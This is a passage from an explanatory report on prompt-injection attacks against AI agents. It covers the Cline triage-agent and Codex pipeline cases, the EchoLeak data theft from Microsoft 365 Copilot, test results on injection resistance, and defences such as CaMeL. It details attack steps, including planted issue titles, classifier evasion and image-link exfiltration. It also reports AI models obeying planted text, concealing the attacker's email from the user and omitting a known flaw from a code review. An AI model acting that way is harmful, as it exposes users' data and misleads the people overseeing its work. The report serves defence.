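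After the attack, Nx stopped using a stored token to publish. It now ties npm releases to the project's own build pipeline, and a person has to approve each one with a second form of identification. Strumpflohner thinks the team's critical mistake was that anyone who gained access to the repository could also publish packages. An intruder who altered the repository would now still need a person's approval for the changes to reach Nx's users.

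The same principle applies on a laptop. A token that lets the agent propose changes to one repository is much less useful to a thief than one that gives access to everything the developer can reach. Short token lifetimes also help. The attackers began making private repositories public about two days after the malicious Nx packages appeared, so a GitHub token that expired after eight hours would have been useless to them by then. Expiry would not have prevented the first uploads, which the malware made as soon as it had searched the machine.

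### Verified plugins

Checking a plugin against its pinned version shows only that the installed code is the code someone approved. The reviewer may have missed a problem, especially in a skill, where an attack can be written in ordinary sentences. Red Hat calls malicious content in skills the one danger on its list with "no automated defense". SentinelOne's *When Your AI Coding Plugin Starts Picking Your Dependencies* adds that a marketplace skill can influence which dependencies an agent installs, so a firm that reviews its plugins still needs a list of approved packages.

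Many plugins have no pin, so reinstalling one fetches whatever its repository contains at that moment. A firm can avoid this by keeping its own small marketplace of reviewed, pinned plugins and blocking all others. KBY Technologies' *GitHub Copilot Plugin-Only Setting and Agent 365 Audit Streaming* describes a setting, added in November 2026, that helps with the blocking by letting administrators require that all skills, extensions and similar add-ons for Copilot come through plugins. Administrators then have one route to control instead of several. But the setting also sends every add-on through an installer that, in late September, still did not verify its pins. Until GitHub adds that check, a firm that turns the setting on should accept only plugins stored on GitHub, where the rule on branch names blocks the known attack on Copilot.

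## The Cline compromise: an AI agent in a release pipeline

A coding agent on a laptop usually starts work at its owner's request, but many open-source projects also run agents on GitHub's servers, where a stranger can start one by filing a bug report. The project behind Cline, an open-source coding agent with more than 5 million installs, used this setup from December 2025 to February 2026. Eight days after a researcher publicly disclosed the setup's dangers, somebody published an unauthorized version of Cline.

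### Why projects let agents read bug reports

A popular project gets more bug reports than its maintainers can answer promptly. Triage means deciding whether each report describes a new fault, repeats an old one or asks a question, then labelling it and requesting any missing details. This takes some judgement and a lot of patience, so it is a natural job for a language model. Projects also use agents to review proposed changes, because an agent can comment within minutes, while a newcomer may wait days for a volunteer.

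On GitHub, these agents usually run in GitHub Actions, a service that carries out a series of steps (a workflow) whenever a certain event occurs, such as a proposed change or a new issue (a bug report or request). Many projects also use it to build and publish their releases. GitHub gives each run a temporary token for acting on the repository, and maintainers can add other credentials. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) found about 30,300 workflow files that referred to Anthropic's ready-made step for running Claude, and another 2,200 or so that used OpenAI's equivalent for Codex.

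An agent in such a workflow reads text from strangers, holds some of the project's credentials, and can post output where those strangers will see it. Willison calls this combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out the "lethal trifecta". A triage agent must read untrusted content, so a project has to limit the other two.

Most projects seem to manage this, or at least avoid the worst mistakes. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examined 13,392 workflows that used AI and confirmed that outsiders could exploit 496 of them, or 3.7 percent. In 429 of those, the outsider only had to write in an issue. The researchers confirmed the cases by reading the workflows, not by attacking them, and their scanner missed some, so the true number could be somewhat higher or lower.

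### Cline's triage agent

On 21 December 2025, Cline's maintainers added a workflow that ran Claude whenever someone opened an issue. Adnan Khan, who had spotted the flaw in Nx four months earlier, describes the set-up in *Clinejection*. One setting let any GitHub user trigger Claude, and another let Claude run commands, change files, read code and search the web. The workflow also copied the issue's title into Claude's instructions, so anyone with a free account could add a sentence to them.

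Khan tested this on a copy of the repository, using his own Anthropic key. He wrote a title containing an instruction to install a package, and Claude followed it in every attempt. The package's code ran during installation, before the model could inspect it.

Cline had taken some precautions. The agent's token could read the project's code and edit issues but not change the code, and the triage workflow did not contain the keys for publishing releases. The weak point was the cache, where GitHub stores downloaded components so that later runs start faster. Workflows on the project's main branch shared one cache, and Cline's nightly release, a trial version that the pipeline published automatically, took some of its components from it. Someone who controlled the triage run could therefore leave altered components in the cache, and the nightly release would run them with access to the publishing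 keys.

Cline's regular releases did not use the cache, and a maintainer had to approve them. But the keys for the nightly version could also publish regular versions, so a thief with a nightly key could skip the approval. Two marketplaces for editor extensions, Microsoft's VS Code Marketplace and OpenVSX, tie a key to the publisher instead of to one product, and on npm Cline used the same package for both kinds of release.

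### What the attacker is known to have done

Khan demonstrated only the first step, in which a title makes Claude run a stranger's code. He had used the cache technique in research on other projects but did not try it on Cline's real releases.

Someone other than Khan may have exploited the flaw in Cline's triage agent. Between 31 January and 3 February, Cline's nightly release failed several times, and the failures resembled the traces left by Khan's publicly available cache-tampering tool. On 10 February, an anonymous person emailed Khan and claimed to have working npm and OpenVSX credentials for Cline. Khan considers the triage agent the most obvious way in but says it is unclear whether the intruder used it. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) states that the attacker exploited the same flaw, which is probably right but not established by the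 evidence. Nobody has published a record of a GitHub issue that started the attack, if one did.

At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used a stolen npm token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. According to Cline's *Post-mortem*, this release differed from the previous one only in its version number and an added instruction to install OpenClaw, the open-source AI agent with more than 300 security advisories. It remained the latest version for about eight hours, until Cline published a clean one at 11:23 a.m. Seven minutes later, Cline marked 2.3.0 as a version to avoid. StepSecurity, a company that protects build pipelines, put the number of downloads at about 4,000. Cline found no unauthorized versions of its editor extensions.

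OpenClaw can run commands, open files and browse the web, so Cline understates the risk when it maintains that OpenClaw "does not pose a security risk". Snyk points out that an attacker who could send instructions to OpenClaw would need no other malware on the victim's computer. Still, neither company reports that anyone used it this way, and GitHub's advisory rates the incident as low in severity. The damage was small because the attacker chose to install OpenClaw, but they could have used the same token to publish a program that stole users' passwords.

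### The unanswered report and the surviving token

Khan reported the flaw on 1 January through GitHub's private reporting system and by email to Cline's security address. He then wrote to one of Cline's developers, to its chief executive and to the security address again, and received only a ticket number. On 9 February, 39 days after his first report, he published his findings, and Cline removed the triage agent within half an hour.

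Cline's silence probably did more harm than Khan's disclosure. The usual argument for keeping quiet is that publishing an unrepaired flaw also informs attackers, but here the suspicious failures had begun nine days before Khan published, and Aikido had publicly described the same kind of misconfiguration in December. Other projects can be even harder to warn. Of the 187 new vulnerabilities that Wang and colleagues chose to report first, 102 were in projects that offered no private way to receive a report.

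While then replacing its publishing credentials, Cline deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active, which directly allowed the February release. Staff saw no active tokens on npm's management page for the organization, but that page did not include the exposed one. After Khan forwarded the anonymous email, Cline told him on 11 February that it had revoked every publishing credential. The attacker used the exposed token six days later.

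Trying to use the old token would have revealed the problem in about a minute. Cline now checks each credential directly when revoking it. Removing the triage agent was necessary, but it could not help once someone had copied the token.

### A similar weakness in the Codex repository

OpenAI also used an agent to sort new issues by suggesting labels for them in the public repository for Codex, its coding agent. Any GitHub user could trigger the sorting agent, and its instructions included each issue's title and text.

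Worty and Madder (2026), who work for the security firm Depi, describe in *Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining* how they worked from a planted instruction towards the official Codex package on npm. They say they gained control over the publishing pipeline. Antipov (2026), in *Песочница Codex не удержала ИИ-агента*, an article on a Russian security site, reports more cautiously that Depi made the agent run commands and obtained GitHub tokens in its own test environment, but did not publish an altered version of Codex.

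Antipov gives two reasons to doubt that the whole attack would have worked on OpenAI's repository. OpenAI ran the agent in read-only mode, whereas Depi tested its sandbox escape in a mode that let the agent write to the project's folder. GitHub had also restricted its caches in June, which may have blocked a later step. So Depi's headline suggests more than Depi showed, which was a serious weakness and a plausible route from there to a release.

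OpenAI had earlier notice of the basic problem. Wang and colleagues used this workflow as their main example in May 2026. They listed OpenAI's response to their report as "Acknowledged", while most other projects on the list had fixed their workflows. OpenAI may have considered the sandbox sufficient. After Depi's report, it replaced the agent with a call to a model that has no tools for running commands. It initially paid Depi $1,000, and the final assessment was still pending in mid-November. Antipov found no sign of an infected release, and Codex users did not need to install a fix.

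OpenAI lost little by removing the model's ability to run commands, because choosing a label from a list never required it. However, a model without tools can still cause trouble if a later step relies on its answer. Of the 496 exploitable workflows that Wang and colleagues found, 393 used a component called ai-inference, which only returns text. In a typical case, a script then put that text into a command, the same mistake that let attackers into Nx. A labelling script should therefore accept only labels from a fixed list, so that the worst result is a bug report with the wrong label.

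### A control for each link

Several boundaries had to fail before a stranger's sentence could affect a release. In both projects, a control at any of the first three links in this table could have stopped the attack or made it much harder:

| Link | Cline | Codex | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can start the agent | Any GitHub user | Any GitHub user | Limit it to trusted people, or give it almost no power |
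| What the agent can do | Run commands and change files | Run commands in a sandbox | Read-only tools and credentials |
| What triage shares with releases | A cache | A cache, which GitHub restricted in June | Separate caches, and none for releases |
| How the project publishes | A long-lived token, valid for nightly and regular versions | Short-lived credentials | Short-lived credentials that only the release process can obtain |
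| What users can check | Version 2.3.0 had no provenance | Nobody published a false release | Signed provenance from an isolated build |

The first control is often missing from the tools that projects use. Wang and colleagues found that only 21 of 1,033 ready-made AI steps for GitHub Actions had a setting for who could trigger them. Anthropic's and OpenAI's steps both had one, but Cline and OpenAI had each set it to let anyone trigger the step. That was careless but understandable, because a triage agent that ignores strangers would ignore many of the people who report bugs.

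Isbarov and colleagues measured this trade-off for agents that review proposed changes. They ran real workflows in temporary repositories and tried nine attacks, all of which worked when the project had no defences. Refusing to review changes from people outside a trusted list stopped all nine, but newcomers no longer got a review. Restricting the agent's tools left five attacks working and broke one of five ordinary tasks. The simplest measure, a one-line setting that keeps GitHub's standard download step from leaving a token on the disk, stopped three attacks without breaking any of the tasks, so a project has little reason not to use it.

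Read-only credentials would not have been enough to protect Cline. Its agent's token already could not change code, but the agent could still run commands, and any command it ran could reach the cache. Khan recommends limiting a triage agent to reading files and using the few GitHub commands it needs.

Separating triage from releases would have protected Cline even if the agent had followed every stranger's instructions. The SSDF had recommended dedicated build environments since 2022. Cline has stopped using caches in any workflow that handles publishing credentials, which makes its builds a few minutes slower. GitHub has since made part of the separation automatic. Under GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026), a run that an outsider can start can still read the main branch's cache but can no longer write to it. This would have blocked the route that Khan described.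 GitHub has also added a setting that limits cache access for individual workflows, and lists that specify who can start them.

Short-lived publishing credentials deal with the mistake Cline made in February. In npm's version, called trusted publishing, the build pipeline proves its identity to the registry and receives permission for that one run, so the project needs no permanent token that could be stolen or forgotten. Endor Labs' *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw* suggests that Cline had already set up trusted publishing, and that the attacker got around it with the old token. Short-lived credentials give a project little protection until it has revoked every long-lived one.

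Trusted publishing can also have flaws of its own. Adebayo (2026), in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers*, reports one in npm's system that exposed packages with a combined 10 million downloads. Short-lived credentials also don't help against an attacker whose code is already running inside the release process.

### Valid provenance for a corrupted build

According to StepSecurity, version 2.3.0 lacked the signed provenance that Cline's genuine releases carried. As with Nx, npm installed the package anyway, so provenance protected only users who had set their computers to refuse packages without it.

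In May 2026, provenance failed in a way that is harder to fix. Attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a family of tools for building web applications. The security company Rapid7 reports that they were all published within about six minutes. The break-in did not involve an AI agent. An outsider proposed a change, and an automated check ran their code with the project's own privileges. That code altered the shared cache, and the release process later loaded the altered components. The attackers' code then took the short-lived publishing credential during the release run and used it to publish the malicious versions.

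All 84 versions had valid provenance. SLSA (2026), the group behind a widely used framework for supply-chain security, explains that a provenance record describes what the build service observed, such as the repository, the source code version and the workflow that ran. These details were all correct for TanStack, but the record did not show that the cache contained something the maintainers had never put there.

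The same could happen to the firm that makes appointment software if its pipeline built the reminder program from the correct source code but took a tampered time-zone library from a cache. The signed record would accurately show that the firm's pipeline had built the program from that source. A clinic that checked the signature would confirm that the package came from the firm, and would then install the tampered library.

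SLSA's levels distinguish these situations. At Build Level 2, which npm's provenance reaches, a hosted service produces and signs the record. This protects well against an impostor who uploads a package from somewhere else. Level 3 also requires isolation, so that one build cannot alter another's cache and no build step can reach the signing key. SLSA says that a service meeting Level 3 would have prevented this attack. That claim follows directly from the rules on caches, though SLSA has an obvious interest in making it. SLSA also admits that projects on GitHub currently reach Level 3 by using a shared workflow, so they have to trust whoever controls it.

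Even perfect isolation would not help if the project's own code were malicious or if outsiders could start a genuine release. In August 2026, attackers published ten malicious versions of a package for generating code. Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports that all ten had valid provenance. According to StepSecurity, the release process started whenever someone commented "npm publish" on a proposed change, without checking who the commenter was.

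Monitoring can catch some of what provenance misses. Both TanStack runs that published malware failed, because the project's tests found a problem after the packages were already out. An alert for any release from a failed run would have warned the maintainers within minutes. An independent group could also build the same source code on its own machines and compare the results. This would expose a tampered cache, but only for software that builds identically every time.

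### How much the model changed

The TanStack and August attacks are good evidence that Cline's problem was an old one, because neither relied on a language model misreading anything. The same is true of the 2024 attack on Ultralytics, a maker of image-recognition software, in which outsiders used a badly configured workflow to put malicious code into releases. GitHub (2026) says that running an outsider's code with a project's privileges has caused multiple supply-chain incidents, and it now blocks the common forms of this by default.

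Cline's fixes were also old security measures. An engineer who had never heard of prompt injection could have recommended separate caches, separate keys and a proper check that the old token no longer worked. Cline itself concludes that running an agent with these settings was "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access", meaning the ability to run any command. Maintainers who had seen it that way would probably never have enabled the agent.

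But two companies that make coding agents did switch such an agent on, so the comparison is probably easier to see in hindsight. A script that labels issues by keyword has no reason to run arbitrary commands, but an agent is more useful when it can, and the people who configure it are thinking about the bug reports they want it to investigate. The model also makes the attack easier, since Khan needed only a persuasive issue title, while the Ultralytics attackers had to get code into the pipeline.

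The risk also depends on the model and the wording, which is unusual for a pipeline flaw. Isbarov and colleagues tried to steer nine models with text in issues and proposed changes, and six resisted every attempt. Two of those six were from the same generation as Claude Opus 4.5, which followed Khan's instructions every time. The two experiments used different wording and goals, so a model that resists one set of attacks may still be vulnerable to another. Each attack also ran only five times, and five failures in a row are compatible with a true success rate as high as 43 percent.

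Most models did much worse when the instructions came in a configuration file. Coding agents look for files such as CLAUDE.md, where a project's maintainers write standing instructions. An outsider can include such a file in a proposed change, and the software around the model may load it as if the maintainers had written it. Seven of the nine models followed the attacker's instructions in both attacks that used this method. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted both, so training can help against it. Loading these files only from the project's own approved code is a more dependable protection.

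A model producer could therefore have made the Cline compromise less likely by training Claude to resist planted instructions. But it could not have known that Cline's triage agent shared a cache with the nightly release, or that the nightly keys could publish everything. If Cline had separated the cache and restricted the keys, a deceived agent could still have posted bad replies and perhaps leaked the key billed for its use of Claude, but it could not have affected a release. For agents that only sort bug reports, the view that this is an old mistake exploited in a new way is mostly right.

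It is less convincing for agents that review code. In one of the *GitInject* experiments, an outsider proposed a change with a security flaw and included a note in a configuration file that another team would check that kind of code. Claude did not mention the flaw in its review, although it had reported the flaw when the file was absent. The attack used no commands and stole no credentials, so read-only access and separate caches would not have stopped it. Removing the agent's permission to merge changes did not restore the warning either, and a maintainer who relied on the clean review would have merged the flaw by hand.

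## EchoLeak: a data-theft flaw in a deployed office assistant

Cline's triage agent was dangerous because it could run commands and strangers could influence it. An office assistant usually can't run commands, but it can read its user's confidential files. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that they could steal such files through Microsoft 365 Copilot by sending the user an email. They named the flaw EchoLeak, and it is listed in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-32711.

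Microsoft 365 Copilot, a different product from GitHub Copilot, works inside Outlook, Teams and other office programs. It drafts emails, summarises documents and answers questions about a company's own information. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports that more than 10,000 businesses had adopted it by mid-2024.

### From an email to a stolen document

When an employee asks a question, Copilot searches the emails and files that the employee can open and includes whatever looks relevant in the model's input. The search can pick up an email from a stranger, so the attacker needs no account at the company and no malware. Security researchers call this a zero-click attack because the employee doesn't have to click on anything, although the employee does have to ask Copilot a question that leads it to retrieve the email.

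Microsoft had put a classifier in front of the model to detect planted instructions. It would have flagged an email that told Copilot to ignore its previous instructions. But the researchers worded their email as an ordinary request for the employee to compile some project files for compliance reasons, and added that the answer should not mention the email. The classifier did not flag it, and the model followed the request and left the email out of its answer, so the employee had no hint that an outsider was involved.

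Copilot could not send emails by itself, so the stolen text had to leave inside the answer. The planted instructions told the model to include a link to the attacker's server, with the confidential text in the web address. Copilot's software removed outside links from answers, but only when the address came directly after the link's text. Markdown, Copilot's formatting notation, also lets a writer put the address at the end, like a footnote. The filter missed that form, so an employee who clicked the link would have sent the data to the attacker.

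The researchers then replaced the link with a picture, because a browser fetches pictures as soon as it displays a page. If the picture's address contains a secret, the request delivers that secret to whoever runs the server. Copilot's page had a safeguard against this too, a list of the sites from which the browser could load content. The list did not include the attacker's server, but it did include a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch previews from any address it received. The browser requested the picture through this service, which passed the request to the attacker's server with the secret still in the address.

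The model and the classifier both failed to treat the email as an attack. The other two gaps were in ordinary web software, the link filter and the list of approved sites. Testing the model alone would not have revealed them, but a tester could have found both without a model by writing a fake answer containing a footnote-style image and watching what the browser fetched. The Teams service was harmless enough for its original purpose, and it became a way to send data out only when Microsoft allowed a page containing both private data and a stranger's text to use it.

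### The repair and the question of victims

Aim reported the flaw privately in January. Microsoft began repairs in the spring, finished them on its own servers in May, and disclosed the flaw jointly with Aim on 11 June. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* gives its severity as 9.3 out of 10. Customers did not have to install anything, so they avoided the trouble that Claude Code users had with the unannounced Plugin4Shell fix, but they could not fix the flaw themselves during the four months before Microsoft did.

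According to Reddy and Gujral, Copilot now strips footnote-style links and embedded images from incoming outside content. They also cite reports of new options to keep Copilot from using outside communications in some situations. The first change removes the notation the attack relied on, but an attacker can still describe a link in plain words and have the model write it. Restricting outside communications is the more robust fix because it works regardless of the email's wording.

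Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used EchoLeak against a customer, and Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users* reports the company's assurance that no attacker had reached sensitive user data. A victim could hardly have contradicted this, since the theft would have looked like a picture that failed to load. Microsoft ran both Copilot and the Teams service, so it was better placed than anyone else to look for traces, but outsiders cannot check what it found.

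The only people known to have exploited EchoLeak are the researchers who reported it, so Reddy and Gujral overstate slightly when they call it the first known case of an attacker using prompt injection to steal data from a product in use. EchoLeak was new in that the user didn't have to click anything, but *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Willison, 2025) points out that a dozen products had already had flaws that leaked data through links in much the same way.

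### The case for waiting for better models

If the model had ignored the email, the gaps in the link filter and the site list would not have mattered. This supports a serious objection to spending much effort on the software around models. A model that reliably ignored planted instructions would protect every product built on it, including products whose makers had never thought about footnote-style links, and users would not have to give up any features. Models have improved quickly, so a firm might reasonably wonder whether better models will soon solve the problem.

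An experiment from January 2025 shows why one good test result is not enough. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at NIST, used AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces from ETH Zurich. In AgentDojo, an agent works on an ordinary task, such as dealing with someone's email, and comes across text containing instructions to do something harmful. The agent ran on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was among the models most resistant to such attacks. The strongest attack already in AgentDojo succeeded 11 percent of the time.

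The staff and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for this particular model. They developed the attacks on some of the office tasks and tested them on others, to make sure the attacks did not just exploit quirks of the first set. The best new attack succeeded 81 percent of the time, compared with the original 11 percent measured with old attacks. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's simulated bank, travel service and chat program, so an attacker would not need to know a victim's set-up in detail.

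That model is long obsolete, but determined attackers have also succeeded against newer ones. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest run by the security firm Gray Swan, in which more than 400 participants made over 250,000 attempts to attack 13 leading models. Every model failed at least once, which is unsurprising given an average of about 19,000 attempts per model. The differences between models are more informative. Some failed far more often than others, and more capable models were not always more resistant. Attacks that worked on the most resistant models also tended to work on less resistant ones, so an attacker can develop an attack against a resistant model and then use it on many others.

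### What recent system cards report

AI companies publish their own test results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's figures show how fast its browser agents have become more resistant to hijacking. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* reports that, without extra safeguards, 50.7 percent of attempts succeeded against Sonnet 4.6 and 31.5 percent against Opus 4.8, which came out in May 2026. Anthropic's safeguards cut the rate for Opus 4.8 to 0.5 percent, so most of the protection came from those safeguards rather than from the model itself.

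The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on the next model, Opus 5, succeeded in any of 129 browser scenarios. In a broader Gray Swan test, attackers who had 15 attempts succeeded 2.0 percent of the time, down from 5.5 percent for Opus 4.8. Coding agents also improved. Digital Applied's (2026) summary of the Claude Fable 5 system card gives a success rate of 0.41 percent for adaptive attacks, which the attacker adjusts to the model's behaviour, compared with 2.09 percent for Opus 4.8.

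Anthropic's models continued to improve at resisting injection in the autumn. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, calls Mythos 5.1 the company's most robust model to date on an outside benchmark for indirect injection. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reported results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test it included. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Haiku 5.5 largely matched Anthropic's best models against adaptive attacks in coding and computer use. On Gray Swan's benchmark, it was less resistant than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, mainly when it had to operate programs through their windows and buttons.

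TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05 percent of direct attacks, in which a user tries to override the model's instructions, and on average 3.77 percent of indirect attacks, the kind used in EchoLeak. OpenAI used its own automated attacker and test environments, so the 3.77 percent figure doesn't show that Sol is worse than Opus 5, and it doesn't measure the chance of a break-in at a real company.

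Even if 129 randomly chosen scenarios produce no successful attack, the true share of vulnerable scenarios could be as high as 2.3 percent (the upper end of a 95 percent confidence range). Real attackers also do not choose scenarios at random. Still, the drop from 31.5 percent to zero is large and would be hard to explain if training made no difference.

### Two hundred attempts at 0.5 percent

The 0.5 percent for Opus 4.8 with safeguards sounds low, but an attacker can usually try more than once. Each attempt fails 99.5 percent of the time. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one does not affect the chances of another, the chance that all of 200 attempts fail is 0.995^200, or about 37 percent. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

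1 − 0.995^200 ≈ 0.63, or 63 percent.

After about 600 attempts, the chance of at least one success would be 95 percent. Sending 200 emails costs an attacker almost nothing. To keep the risk over that many attempts down to 1 percent, the model could follow no more than about one planted instruction in 20,000, a hundredth of the 0.5 percent rate.

Repeated tests on real models show that the formula can overstate the danger. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives Gray Swan's attack success rates for one, ten and 100 attempts. Superalign, a small blog, quotes similar figures from Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6, and the CAISI staff repeated five of their attacks 25 times each. The last column in this table shows the formula's prediction based on the success rate for one attempt.

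| Model and test | One attempt | Repeated attempts, measured | Repeated attempts, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Opus 4.6 operating a computer's screen, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | Almost 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, five CAISI tasks | 57% | 80% after 25 | Almost 100% |

Much of the gap probably arises because the average combines easy and hard cases. Suppose an attack succeeds 1 percent of the time in half of all situations and never in the other half. The average success rate is 0.5 percent. If that rate applied to every situation, an attacker who made 200 attempts in each would succeed at least once in 63 percent of them. The actual figure is only 43 percent, because repetition doesn't help in the half where the attack never works. CAISI staff found large differences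 between their five tasks. The agent often agreed to download and run a malicious script but seldom completed a long series of steps for stealing and deleting files.

For Opus 5, the formula would convert a 2.0 percent success rate after 15 attempts to about 24 percent after 200. Based on the table, the real figure for the same set of attacks is probably lower. But measured rates also rise substantially with repetition. With Anthropic's safeguards on, attackers succeeded against Opus 4.6 in 57.1 percent of the screen tests after 200 attempts. The same model resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, so a single figure for a model can mislead.

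The formula can also understate the risk, because attackers learn from failure. The CAISI staff changed the old attack until it worked. An attacker might also rent the same assistant, refine an email against that copy in private and then send the victim only the finished version. The victim's company would see one attempt, with a much higher chance of success than 0.5 percent. But an attacker who has to practise on the victim's own system risks discovery, and the company may block the sender after a few strange emails.

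The attempts can have different targets. If someone sends one email to 200 companies that use the same assistant, the attempts will tend to succeed or fail together, because whatever fools the model at one company will often fool it at the next. The expected number of break-ins is still one, but instead of one victim in most such campaigns, there might be none in nineteen campaigns out of twenty and about 20 in the other. That is arguably worse for the assistant's vendor.

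Whether a low rate is good enough depends on what the assistant can access. A dental clinic whose assistant can access every patient's record would need either a rate far below any in these system cards or a system that strictly limits what a fooled model can do.

### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

Programmers stopped SQL injection, an attack named after the language of database commands, by sending the command separately from data such as a patient's name. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that it is dangerous to expect a similar cure for prompt injection. The Centre published his argument, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, in December 2025.

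His main point is that a database treats commands and values differently, whereas a language model has no such built-in distinction, and training it or marking parts of its input only adds one on top. He therefore thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever stop prompt injection as completely as programmers can stop SQL injection. The Decoder reported that OpenAI made a similar admission the same month.

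David C prefers to think of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its special access for someone who lacks that access. Engineers can usually fix this flaw in ordinary software, but he argues that with a language model they can only make the trick less likely and less harmful. A designer should assume that an attacker could use every tool the model can use. If that risk is unacceptable, the job may not suit a language model. By this standard, nobody should have given Copilot both a company's files and a working route to the attacker's server, however well the classifier performed.

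He also warns against filters that look for known bad phrases. EchoLeak supports this warning, since the researchers got past Microsoft's classifier by wording their attack politely. He is more favourable to monitoring, because an attacker who is still refining an attack will probably cause some failed tool calls, and a company that logs them has a chance to notice before the attack works.

He also points to the history of SQL injection, which was first described in the 1990s. Attacks peaked around 2010, after programmers had built databases into websites everywhere without protecting them. Safer defaults made the flaw rare only after about a decade of break-ins. Companies are now adding language models to most of their software, and this time they may not have a complete fix to adopt later.

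The resistance figures published since then weaken this argument but do not refute it. They show that training can make a model very strongly prefer the user's instructions, which a reader of David C's article might not have expected. But they are still rates from tests, whereas separating the command from the name works for every possible name. The figures also describe the newest models from leading companies. In earlier tests, CAISI found that DeepSeek's models were easier to hijack than leading American ones, and a firm that runs an older or cheaper model does not benefit from Opus 5's resistance.

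### Taking away one of three ingredients

EchoLeak needed all three parts of Willison's "lethal trifecta" (access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out). Microsoft could have stopped the attack by removing any one of them.

These restrictions would limit Copilot's usefulness to very different degrees. Copilot could do little without access to the company's files. If it ignored all email from outsiders, an employee could no longer ask it to compare a supplier's offer with the department's budget. Blocking outside pictures and links would be much less disruptive, since the employee would lose a few logos and occasionally have to look up a web page by hand.

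Stopping data from leaving is difficult because developers have to find every route it could take. Microsoft had blocked the obvious routes but overlooked one of its own services. A firm that trusted GitHub would likewise have left open the route that the Nx malware used. An assistant that sends emails or calendar invitations has to be able to send data out. A person could approve each message to a new outside address, which is a small burden if such messages are rare.

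Blocking every route by which data could leave prevents theft even when someone fools the model, but it doesn't prevent other kinds of harm. A planted instruction could still make the assistant tell an employee that a supplier has a new bank account, and the employee might then pay a fraudster. Keeping outsiders' text away from the model would prevent this as well, but the assistant could then no longer help employees with that text.

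David C recommends a more flexible version, taken from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its permissions should drop to what that person can access. Copilot could then read confidential files when answering an employee's question, but not after an outsider's email entered the conversation. The supplier comparison would still be impossible, but most other requests would work as before.

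### Separating the plan from the data

Some tasks, such as the supplier comparison, need both private files and outside text. CaMeL, a system by researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, is meant to make this combination safer. It divides the work between two language models. The first receives the user's request and writes a short program as a plan for carrying it out, without reading any outside text. The second reads the outside text and extracts the information the plan needs, but it can't use any tools. Ordinary software then carries out the plan.

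Suppose a dental receptionist asks, "Send the man who wrote this morning the date of his daughter's next appointment." The first model writes a plan with four steps: find the message, get the child's name from it, look up her appointment and reply to the sender. The second model reads the message and returns a name. If the message also contains an instruction to email the clinic's patient list to a stranger, the list isn't sent, because the plan has no such step and the second model can't add one.

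The father could still write the name of somebody else's daughter. CaMeL therefore labels every piece of data with its origin and checks the labels before each tool use (*Operationalizing CaMeL*, 2025). The clinic could set a rule that appointment details may go only to an address in that patient's record. The software would then refuse to send the reply, even though the plan was sound and both models had worked correctly. Because these checks treat the models as black boxes, they work equally well with a model that is easy to fool.

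*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that CaMeL was substantially more secure than three simpler defences in AgentDojo, the same simulated workplaces that CAISI used. One limits the agent to the tools its task seems to need, another marks outside text as data, and the third repeats the user's request after the outside text. The drop in completed tasks with CaMeL was comparatively modest, but it may be larger in a real office because AgentDojo's tasks are mostly short and well defined.

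One reason is that CaMeL has to make its plan before it reads anything. This works for a request to send an appointment date, but not for a request to deal with whatever is in the inbox, because the right steps depend on the contents of the emails. If the first model can read the emails and revise its plan, the protection is lost. A coding agent that has to work out why a test fails has the same problem. Someone also has to write the rules about which data may go where, and the dental firm would have to keep them up to date for every clinic.

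CaMeL's own software has weaknesses too. It writes its plans in a restricted form of Python, a general-purpose language with features that make it hard to prove where data can flow. *Operationalizing CaMeL* proposes a simpler, purpose-built language. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* examines a further problem in systems with several agents. Instructions planted in one agent's database can travel to another agent in a message, and the second agent may treat the message as coming from a trusted source.

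Even a perfect version of CaMeL would not necessarily have stopped EchoLeak. The employee's question called for a simple, legitimate plan to search the files and emails, summarise them and display the summary. The planted instruction could still have led the second model to add a picture whose web address contained confidential data, and the browser would have fetched it. CaMeL's labels would have shown that the summary mixed confidential files with a stranger's email, but a rule would have blocked the display only if somebody at Microsoft had realised that displaying a picture can send data out.

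## Coding agents that damaged live systems without an attacker

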